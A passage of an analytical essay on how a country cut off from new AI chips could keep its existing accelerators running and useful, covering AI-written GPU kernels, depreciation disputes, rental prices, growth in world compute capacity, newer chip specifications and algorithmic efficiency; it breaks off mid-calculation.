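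AI models have quickly become better at writing kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could write correct kernels that ran at least as fast as PyTorch's own, and the best models succeeded in fewer than 20% of cases. ByteDance and Tsinghua University then trained a model specifically for this work. *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports that the model's kernels beat PyTorch's optimising compiler, a harder standard than PyTorch's default mode, on all the tasks in KernelBench's two easier levels and 92% of those in the hardest. ByteDance is a Chinese company, so an American refusal to supply AI models would not take this system away.

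These tools also work on the chips that a holdout is likely to own. *LLM4LLM* (August 2026) tested its system on KernelBench's middle level. The system beat PyTorch's default mode on 97% of tasks on an A100 and 95% on an H100. The typical speed-up was about 2.7 times on the A100 and 2.6 times on the H100.

Replacing Nvidia's closed libraries is harder, because the company's engineers have tuned them for years. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) found that, in several cases, AI agents' code matched or beat cuBLAS and cuSPARSE, Nvidia's library for matrices that are mostly zeros. That falls well short of replacing either library, but a holdout would need new kernels only for what the old libraries lacked.

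High benchmark scores overstate how much engineering work the tools save. Brodsky (2026) points out in *Kernel Forge* that most of these tools produce separate pieces of code, which developers must then fit back into a working model by hand. Brodsky's tool is meant to reduce that work. With 50 attempts per kernel, it produced 14 kernels that beat PyTorch's default mode, with speed-ups of up to 2.83 times.

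Errors are a more serious worry. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) criticises the usual benchmarks for checking each kernel on small data samples of one fixed shape, so a kernel can pass and still give wrong answers on other inputs. A subtle error could spoil a training run that takes months. Formal proofs can address this problem, and by June 2026 coding agents had written provably correct kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's easiest level.

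AI-written kernels do not replace the firmware or the closed part of the driver. A serious firmware flaw would probably remain until someone obtained Nvidia's patch, since only Nvidia can sign a new version. The holdout could limit the damage by keeping outsiders off the affected machines, which is practical for a government laboratory but not for a business that rents them out.

Software maintenance costs about the same however many chips a country has, so large holdouts pay less per chip. Suppose the work takes 300 engineers at $200,000 each, or $60 million a year. That is $30 a year for each of China's 2 million H100-equivalents. A country with 10,000 chips would pay $6,000 a year per chip, more than twice the highest price that one Shenzhen firm charged to repair a GPU. But copying software costs little, so a small holdout could use whatever Chinese companies published or were willing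 to sell.

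## When owners retire chips that still work

Owners sometimes retire accelerators that still work, and the yearly loss rate, *d*, includes these retirements as well as breakdowns. People often estimate these retirements from company accounts, where companies typically spread a chip's cost over four to six years, but many owners keep chips running long after that period ends.

### Depreciation and the Burry dispute

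A company that buys a $40,000 chip deducts the price from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the chip. This is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives an example in which the yearly charge is $10,000 if the chip is expected to last four years and $5,000 if it is expected to last eight. The longer estimate raises profits in the early years, although nothing in the data centre has changed.

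| Company | Assumed life of servers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for the rest |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, CoreWeave | Six years |
| Lambda | Five years |
| Nebius | Four years |

The figures for Amazon and Meta come from their own disclosures, and the rest come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Lambda and Nebius are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.

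In January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long servers last in opposite directions. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. The cut added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta raised its estimate to 5.5 years, which it expected to lower its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). Both companies know their own hardware well, so the disagreement suggests that these estimates depend largely on judgement.

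Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, says it is unrealistic to depreciate AI chips over five or six years when Nvidia now brings out a new design roughly every year. In November 2025 he estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and he called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*).

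Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, replied that early A100s were still fully utilised, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The research firm Alpine Macro argued that companies often don't need the latest hardware to run finished models for users, and that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also cited software when he rejected Burry's charge in November 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft both have a financial interest in the answer.

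These replies are good evidence that old chips stay in use, but they don't settle whether the accounting is right. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. It earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third, and Zeoli expects about $12,000 a year after that. A six-year depreciation schedule deducts $6,667 every year, so reported profit is high at first and falls later. Zeoli objects to this timing but thinks a six-year life is reasonable.

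Burry could be right that current profits are overstated while Kress is right that the chips are still busy. Only Kress's point matters for a coalition that refuses to sell new chips, because a fully written-off accelerator computes as fast as it did before.

### The retirement rule

An owner deciding whether to keep a chip should ignore its purchase price, because switching the chip off won't recover that money. The chip is worth running as long as it earns more per hour than the owner spends on power, space and repairs.

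Zeoli applies this to the A100. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020. By September 2026 the rent had fallen to between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, a decline of about 18% a year. Keeping one running cost about $0.40 an hour, roughly 5 cents for power and 36 cents for space in a data centre, so the rent was still two and a half to four times the running cost.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median advertised rent in November 2026 at $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and the faster H100. The median for older chips was $1.06, although some of those may have been advertised but not rented.

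The running cost is harder to check, and $0.40 is probably somewhat low. An A100's share of a busy server's power is about 0.8 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost 8 cents an hour instead of 5. Zeoli's figure also leaves out repairs. If 4% of A100s failed each year and the owner replaced them at $10,000 each, roughly the recent price in China, that would add about 5 cents. Owners must also pay for space when nobody is renting the chip. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, which publishes rental price indices, found that customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer in March 2026 and 90% in September. At the March occupancy, an owner with running costs of 50 cents an hour would break even at 68 cents per rented hour, still well below $1.02.

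Ornn's price estimates for long contracts also imply that an A100 will rent in the fourth and fifth years of a contract for 74% of the current monthly price. If the current price is at the bottom of Zeoli's range, that would be about 75 cents an hour in 2030 and 2031, when the design will be more than ten years old. Nobody has promised to trade at these estimates, but they suggest that the A100 will still cover its running cost then.

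Old chips are in demand partly because they can be cheap for the work they do. Ornn calculates that an A100 at full use produced a million tokens (the word fragments language models process) for 12 cents with one open model, while the cost on an H100 was 27 cents. The two measurements came from different software set-ups, so the gap may be exaggerated. With another model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the cost per token was about the same on both chips.

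### When a newer chip pushes out an old one

An owner with enough space and power can buy a new chip and keep the old one running beside it, so a newer chip does not by itself make an old one worthless. Replacing the old chip makes sense only when space or power is short and the new chip would earn enough extra from the same space or power to cover its price.

Suppose a data centre has used all its electricity. Five A100s at 400 watts each draw as much power as two B200s at 1,000 watts each. Assume that either set costs $2 an hour to run, and that a B200 costs $50,000 with its share of the server and brings in rent for 30,000 hours, or about five years at 70% occupancy. The purchase price then comes to $1.67 per rented hour for each B200. Ignoring interest and idle time, the two sets would earn:

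| | Rent per chip | Left after running costs and purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Five A100s, low rent | $1.02 | $3.10 an hour |
| Five A100s, high rent | $1.58 | $5.90 an hour |
| Two B200s, low rent | $3.68 | $2.03 an hour |
| Two B200s, high rent | $9.52 | $13.71 an hour |

The A100s have no purchase cost in this table because the owner has already paid for them. Replacing them pays once a B200 rents for somewhere between $4.20 and $5.60 an hour, and sources disagree about whether rents are that high. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives $3.68 for April 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. The market tightened between those dates, but TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports a rise of only 28% from May to November. If rents started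 near SemiAnalysis's figure, a 28% rise would put them around $4.70, within the break-even range.

Moving to new chips can also mean rebuilding parts of the data center. Rajgopal points out that new chips may need different power and cooling, and a hall built for air-cooled servers cannot take liquid-cooled racks without modification. This gives owners another reason to leave A100s in place, even if they could buy B200s.

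This kind of retirement increases a country's computing capacity. The owner replaces five A100s with two B200s, which do more work with the same electricity. The country would have fewer working chips but a larger installed stock, measured in H100-equivalents.

### H100 rents since 2023

The H100 matters more than the A100 for most holdouts, because most Nvidia chips in China are from the H100's generation. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli. SemiAnalysis's index, which combines prices from many cloud companies, then fell by more than half in two years.

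| Period | SemiAnalysis index | Typical one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

Customers who committed for a year never paid close to $8, so the steep fall in the index partly reflects the end of a shortage for people who needed chips immediately. H100 contract prices started to climb again after October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open models. By February 2026 there were no H100s left to rent on demand, even though the design was four years old and Nvidia was selling much faster chips.

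In mid-October 2026, customers were paying specialist cloud companies an average of $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, although the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Shares in AI companies then fell sharply in November, but H100 rents did not, at least at first. On November 28 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, up 2.1% in a week.

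There were signs of a surplus by then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply, and brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they did not need. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX cutting its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rents rose. AI companies cannot keep paying more for computing while charging less for its output, so rents may well fall in 2027.

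Rents would have to fall a very long way before owners scrapped their H100s. If an H100 costs 40 cents an hour to run, as Zeoli assumes, its rent could fall 85% from October's level before an owner with steady customers did better by switching it off. If it costs 80 cents, rent would still have to fall about 70%. A glut on that scale would hurt investors badly but leave most of the chips running.

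### How long operators keep old chips

Operators' behaviour fits the rule. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said a customer had signed a contract for A100s running into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. He had said earlier that when the first contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation in late 2025, according to its head of infrastructure. The companies chose which examples to publicise, but Ornn's occupancy figures for the A100 are consistent with them.

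Cloud companies eventually retire old chips. On September 21, 2026, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2016. Microsoft Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, when the design was eight years old. Both companies dropped the K80 when it was about seven years old. Zeoli says that chip failure was not the reason for any of these retirements.

Those ages run from each chip's launch, and many of the machines were a year or two younger. An owner that withdraws a chip from a public cloud can still sell it or use it for internal work. Still, when owners can buy replacements freely, seven to ten years is a better guide than the accounts to how long a design stays in commercial use.

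In Russia, where Nvidia no longer sells chips, Yandex Cloud was still advertising V100s after Azure had retired its own. One company's price list is weak evidence, but it is consistent with owners keeping chips longer when they have fewer ways to replace them.

### Owners who cannot buy replacements

An owner in a holdout that gets no new chips cannot replace its old ones, so the comparison between five A100s and two B200s no longer matters. The owner only has to consider whether a chip earns more than it costs to run.

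Scarcity also makes that test easier to pass. If local companies want more computing and nobody can import chips, they will bid up the rent of the chips already in the country. The time until a chip is no longer worth running is

*T* = ln(*R* ÷ *C*) ÷ *s*,

where *R* is the current rent, *C* is the running cost and *s* is the continuous rate at which the rent falls. With a running cost of 40 cents and rents falling by 18% a year, as the A100's have (*s* ≈ 0.2), the results are:

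| Chip and current rent | At American rents | At twice those rents | At three times those rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 at $1.02 | 5 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| A100 at $1.58 | 7 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| H100 at $2.74 | 10 years | 13 years | 15 years |

The rate at which rents decline is the weakest assumption here. SemiAnalysis's index for the H100 fell faster than 18% a year between 2023 and 2025, and at 25% a year an H100 would have seven years left at American rents instead of ten. But rents fall largely because newer and better chips keep arriving, and a successful refusal to sell would keep those chips out of the holdout. Rents there might then hardly fall, in which case most chips would break down before they became uneconomic to run.

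Prices in China already show some of this effect. A buyer who paid $10,000 for an A100 there would need one and a half to three and a half years to earn that back at Zeoli's rents and 70% occupancy. Buyers paying such prices for five-year-old hardware must expect to run it for several more years or to charge more than Americans do.

The American rule on remote access that took effect in November could widen the difference. Chinese companies that lose access to data centres in Southeast Asia will look for computing at home, which should push up rents in China. Parekh expects the rule to free chips for American developers, which would lower rents in the United States. An American rental index would then be a poor guide to when Chinese owners will retire their chips.

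Scarcity would do less to keep old chips running in a small country that rents most of its chips to foreigners. Those customers can go elsewhere, so the country's cloud companies could charge little more than the world price plus whatever extra customers would pay to avoid screening. If the world price collapsed, the companies might switch off old chips even without replacements. The figures for American rents apply to this case, and even on those figures an A100 is worth running for five to seven years.

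If owners retire almost none of the chips that reached China in 2024 and 2025, and only 1–4% break permanently each year, between 79% and 94% will still be working after six years. For a holdout under a supply cut-off, the loss rate should therefore be close to the rate of permanent failure, with little or nothing added for retirement before the early 2030s. Treating a six-year depreciation schedule as a retirement date would instead imply that all the chips from 2024 and 2025 will be gone by the end of 2031.

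### Scarce electricity, and states that ignore profit

Only very expensive electricity could shorten these lives. If an A100 rents for $1.02 an hour and its space costs 36 cents, 66 cents is left for power. At 0.8 kilowatts, the owner could pay about 80 cents a kilowatt-hour before losing money, or about 50 cents if customers rented the chip only three-quarters of the time. Industrial users in most countries pay a small fraction of that.

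An outright shortage of electricity is different, because owners can't buy more power at any price. A holdout whose grid could supply only some of its chips would run those that did the most valuable work per watt. If it smuggled in some B200s or built efficient chips of its own, it would switch off A100s to free up power for them. Its computing capacity would still grow, and it could keep the idle A100s as spares. If it got no better chips, it would have no reason to retire the old ones unless the government wanted the electricity for something else, such as factories or heating.

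A government that wants computing for military or intelligence work may ignore what a chip could earn in rent and keep it running as long as the work seems worth the expense. At 40 cents an hour each, 100,000 A100s cost about $350 million a year to run around the clock, and less if the government already owns the buildings. Many states could afford that for a programme they considered important, even if the same work would cost far less on newer chips that they could not buy.

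## How fast a fixed stock falls behind the frontier

Breakdowns and retirements should remove only a few percent of a holdout's chips each year. The holdout's share of the world's computing power falls much faster, because everyone else keeps buying. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, lost share similarly. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the capacity of installed Ampere chips rose by about a tenth, according to Epoch AI, but their share of all installed Nvidia capacity fell from 87% to 21% because companies bought so many H100s and other Hopper chips.

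### Growth of world capacity

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the world's AI computing capacity.

| What it measures | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, at 16-bit precision, minus assumed failures | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Quarterly sales by all the main designers, at 8-bit precision | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
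| The same, latest estimate | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

The first two rates differ mainly because one measures growth in the stock of chips and the other growth in sales, over different years. Epoch AI presents 3.3 as the growth of total capacity, but derived it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Sales grew slowly during 2022 and then rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so a trend that starts in 2022 and runs through the boom is steep. The stock grew more smoothly because it also included all the chips bought earlier.

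Gaps in the data probably also make the line a little steeper. The series doesn't include sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei until 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal and estimates that these companies made up under 10% of chip production at that point, but its own table shows them with about 25% of the computing capacity sold that quarter.

The other differences between the two estimates matter less. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's speed at either precision. For the Nvidia estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, which is probably too short. But its estimate of growth stayed at 2.3 times a year when it assumed three or nine years instead.

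*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, gives the latest estimate, published in October 2026. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had booked no revenue from it by July. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Venkat Somala and You, reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, which is evidence against a slowdown.

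The best central assumption seems to be that world capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Growth by a factor *F* corresponds to a continuous yearly rate of *g* = ln *F*, so here *g* is about 0.92. At that rate, a fixed stock loses 60% of its share of world capacity in a year. Chip failures of 1–4% a year add little to that loss.

The world's stock of AI compute may take a while to reach the same growth rate as sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this stock tripled in 2025.

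The largest single sites have grown faster still. The biggest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. A holdout that wants to match the largest training runs therefore falls behind faster than its share of world capacity shrinks.

### Frontier life

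Epoch AI matched 149 leading ("frontier") models to 14 commercial chip designs to estimate frontier life, the time from a design's release to the last frontier model trained on it. It left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still use it for another. For the newer designs, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

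Among the remaining designs, the five that were the V100 or newer had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they had trained an average of only about two frontier models each, compared with nine for the newer ones.

Five designs are a small sample, and the method may understate their typical life because it excludes long-lived designs until developers stop using them. But companies often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the measured lives slightly too long. Epoch AI reports identifying the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models, and thinks that nine of the others could affect the results.

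Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so a frontier life of 3.9 years would end in 2026. H100s that reached China in 2024 would then have had only about two years at the frontier, though nearly all of them should still work.

However, these developers could buy newer chips, so the study can't show that the old ones couldn't do the work. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. About 52,000 A100s have the same total peak speed. At roughly 0.8 kilowatts each, including their share of the server, they would draw about 42 megawatts, which is well within the capacity of a large data centre. Meta had no reason to use A100s in 2024 because it could get H100s.

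A holdout can also train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest language-model training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that pace continued, the 2026 equivalent of Llama 3's run would need 16 to 25 times as much computation. A holdout with 100,000 H100s could do the work of 54 days of such a run in about five to seven months. That delay would hurt a company racing its competitors, but a government might accept it. After another two years of growth at the same pace, matching 54 days of an equivalent run would take at least six years, so training for longer can only temporarily make up for a lack of new chips.

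### What newer chips do better

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to the specifications of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip in each year from 2007 to 2025.

| Specification | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16-bit precision | 69% | 1.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 1.6 years |
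| Memory size | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Power per chip | 9% | 8.5 years |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. It has grown much more slowly than processing speed, so new chips increasingly have to wait for data. An old chip has therefore fallen behind less on work limited by bandwidth, which often includes generating text one token at a time.

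These are theoretical peaks, and long-run averages hide some large one-off gains. In 2017, for instance, Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits designed for the matrix multiplication that AI models use. Together with native support for 16-bit arithmetic a year earlier, they raised speed by roughly a factor of ten. Epoch AI's sales data allow a comparison of the generations that holdouts are likely to own with their successors:

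| Chip | Released | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Rated power | Speed per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 W | 0.55 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 W | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 1,200 W | 1.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 1,400 W | 1.3 |

Old chips are falling behind more slowly in energy efficiency than in speed. A B200 is eight times as fast as an A100 but uses three times as much power, so speed per watt rose by a factor of only 2.7 in about four and a half years. That is roughly 24% a year, less than half the long-run rate. Some of the extra speed comes from using more silicon, since Blackwell chips like the B200 join two large processors in one package.

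Newer chips also gain speed from lower precision. In Epoch AI's data, a B300 is no faster than a B200 at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it can do 14,000 trillion operations a second. An H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic and does about 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, so a B300 can replace seven H100s if a model works well enough at 4 bits. But developers can't keep halving the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's rate of progress, for mixing precisions, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

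Nvidia has also made its newer chips slower at some kinds of work. Performance at 64-bit precision, which scientists need for many physical simulations, peaked with the H100 and has fallen since. A holdout that wanted its chips for those simulations would lose little by missing Blackwell.

Improvements in memory and links between chips can make a new chip much better at running models even when its arithmetic is no faster. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory, and both count as one H100-equivalent. But the H200 runs one 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the investor Wing VC.

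Epoch AI's index of how well chips run models takes into account memory and the links between chips. Using this index, Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One year is too short to establish a trend, but if the difference persists, H100-equivalents will understate how quickly a fixed stock loses its share of the world's capacity to run agents.

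### One new rack against old chips

Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 B200 accelerators. Each has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, and the whole rack has the speed of about 182 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 180 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth for a B200, and 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100. An 80-gigabyte A100 has a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes a second.

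| To match one rack's | H100s needed | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 182 | 577 |
| Memory size | 162 | 162 |
| Memory bandwidth | 172 | about 280 |

The 182 H100s would fill 23 eight-accelerator servers, and the 577 A100s would fill 73. At rated power, the rack's 72 accelerators draw 86 kilowatts, while the H100s would draw 127 (about 1.5 times as much) and the A100s 231 (2.7 times as much).

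The A100s use even more power by comparison once the rest of each server is included. At 0.8 kilowatts each, they would draw about 460 kilowatts, nearly four times the 120 kilowatts of the complete rack. The extra 340 kilowatts would cost about $300,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is less than a tenth of the price of 72 B200s at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. An owner who already has the A100s can afford to run them if the grid can supply the power.

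The penalty for using H100s is smaller than people might expect from a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest, but it grows if the work can use 4-bit arithmetic. Matching a rack of 72 B300s would then take about 500 H100s, which would draw around three and a half times as much power. Rubin will presumably widen the gap again.

### Where more old chips will do

Old chips substitute best for new ones when the work divides into independent jobs. If a model fits in one server, ten servers can run ten copies and serve roughly ten times as many users. Separate AI agents and small experiments can be spread across servers in the same way. A customer who wanted a holdout's unscreened computers for such work would care much more about price and total capacity than about the age of the chips.

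Large models are harder to run on H100s because they may not fit in one server's memory. Wing VC estimates that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Eight H100s have only 640. The owner can store the model at lower precision, which may make it less accurate, or split it between servers. If the model is split, the chips must exchange data for every token over a network that is slower than the links inside a server. In a GB200 rack, all 72 accelerators share fast links and nearly 13,000 gigabytes of memory. Adding more H100 servers lets an owner serve more users, but it does not make up for the lack of those links when one user wants a fast answer from a very large model.

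Chips training one model must also communicate constantly to combine their results. Meta's runs on 16,384 and about 32,000 GPUs show that tens of thousands of chips in eight-GPU servers can work together on one model. Using A100s instead of H100s requires about three times as many chips, along with more cables and switches. If both types of chip fail equally often, the run is also interrupted about three times as often. These problems make a large run less efficient well before they make it impossible.

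A holdout trying to match the largest data centres is likely to run out of chips before it runs out of electricity. SpaceX was aiming to expand Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Matching that would take 70% of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025, which was spread across several kinds of chip and many companies. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, so a site of that size would need around 2 gigawatts with H100s or 3.6 with A100s. China could probably supply that much electricity, but a small country might not be able to.

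### What could slow the growth

World capacity grows because companies spend more each year and each dollar buys more. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Together, these rates imply growth of 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times a year, the same as the measured growth in sales.

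The spending is the more fragile part. AI investment was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. November's fall in AI shares will make it harder to raise money. But Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

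Electricity could also become a limit. If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

A slowdown would help a holdout less than it sounds. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and added 30 million of them that year, which is roughly what the trend implies. The totals would then be:

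| From 2027 onwards | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | 125 million | 313 million |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level, and chips improve 49% a year per dollar | 95 million | 161 million |
| New power stays at its 2026 level, and chips improve 24% a year per watt | 87 million | 133 million |
| Spending halves and stays there, and chips improve 49% a year per dollar | 72 million | 106 million |
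| Nobody adds chips | 50 million | 50 million |

Even if spending halved, the world total would more than double in two years, and a fixed stock would lose over half its share. A financial crash would slow a holdout's relative decline but not stop it. The total would stay at 50 million only if chip production stopped almost completely, for example because a war closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan or governments agreed to halt production.

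Governments might also limit training runs without limiting chips, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The coalition could then keep adding chips to run existing models, and a holdout's share of world capacity would keep falling, but the largest permitted training run would stop growing. If a holdout's old chips were enough for a run above that limit, they would remain enough for as long as they worked. A coalition that restrained its own developers would therefore give up much of the advantage it normally gains by refusing to sell new chips, and would have more reason to bring the holdout's existing chips under the same rules.

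## How better algorithms raise what old chips can do

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a holdout's chips can do more each year even as a few of them break. Engineers call this algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early attempt to quantify it, observed that gains from algorithms multiply with gains from hardware. A holdout that gets no new chips misses the hardware gains, but refusing to sell it chips does little to stop it from using published ideas.

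### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from a model's architecture, or how it arranges its calculations. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, changed how the layers of a network use one another's output. A model with the new design needed 20% less training computation to match a conventional one, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

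Better data may matter more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that it probably explains much of the measured improvement. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use stronger models to write some of it. Training a small model on a larger one's output, known as distillation, can save a great deal of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, but a holdout can avoid that training if it can download or query a model that someone else trained.

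Training methods have improved too. Early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests. Number formats with fewer bits also reduce the memory a model needs and speed up arithmetic on chips that have circuits for those formats.

### How fast the computation falls

The simplest way to measure progress in training is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with successively less computation, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses this method. Other researchers fit an equation relating computation, capability and release date to a large set of models. An Epoch AI team did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and *A Rosetta Stone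 for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did it with more recent ones.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by the price per token. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at downloadable models, which carry little markup because any company can host them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining drop, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

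*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the newest pooled estimate. It gives half the weight to the price-based figure for running models and splits the rest among three estimates for training.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 231 language models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
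| Training, Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Training, MIRI | 60-fold | |
| Running, Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Pooled, Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and a trend fitted to a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that pace continued for a year, it would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement. Another weakness is that the equations usually assume every company has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill argues correcting this could lower one of Epoch's own estimates by up to a factor of nine.

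The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The highest ones measure how cheaply a developer can catch up with an existing capability, including by distillation and by tuning models to the tests. A holdout would mostly be catching up, so 2.5 is probably a cautious figure for it, although tuning to tests inflates the higher figures. The rate also seems to depend on the task's difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a new capability may therefore fall quickly at first, then more slowly as the capability becomes common.

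### More work from fewer chips

Suppose a holdout has 100,000 H100s and loses 10% of them in a year, and that the computation needed for a fixed result falls threefold. The remaining 90,000 chips can then do what would have taken

90,000 × 3 = 270,000

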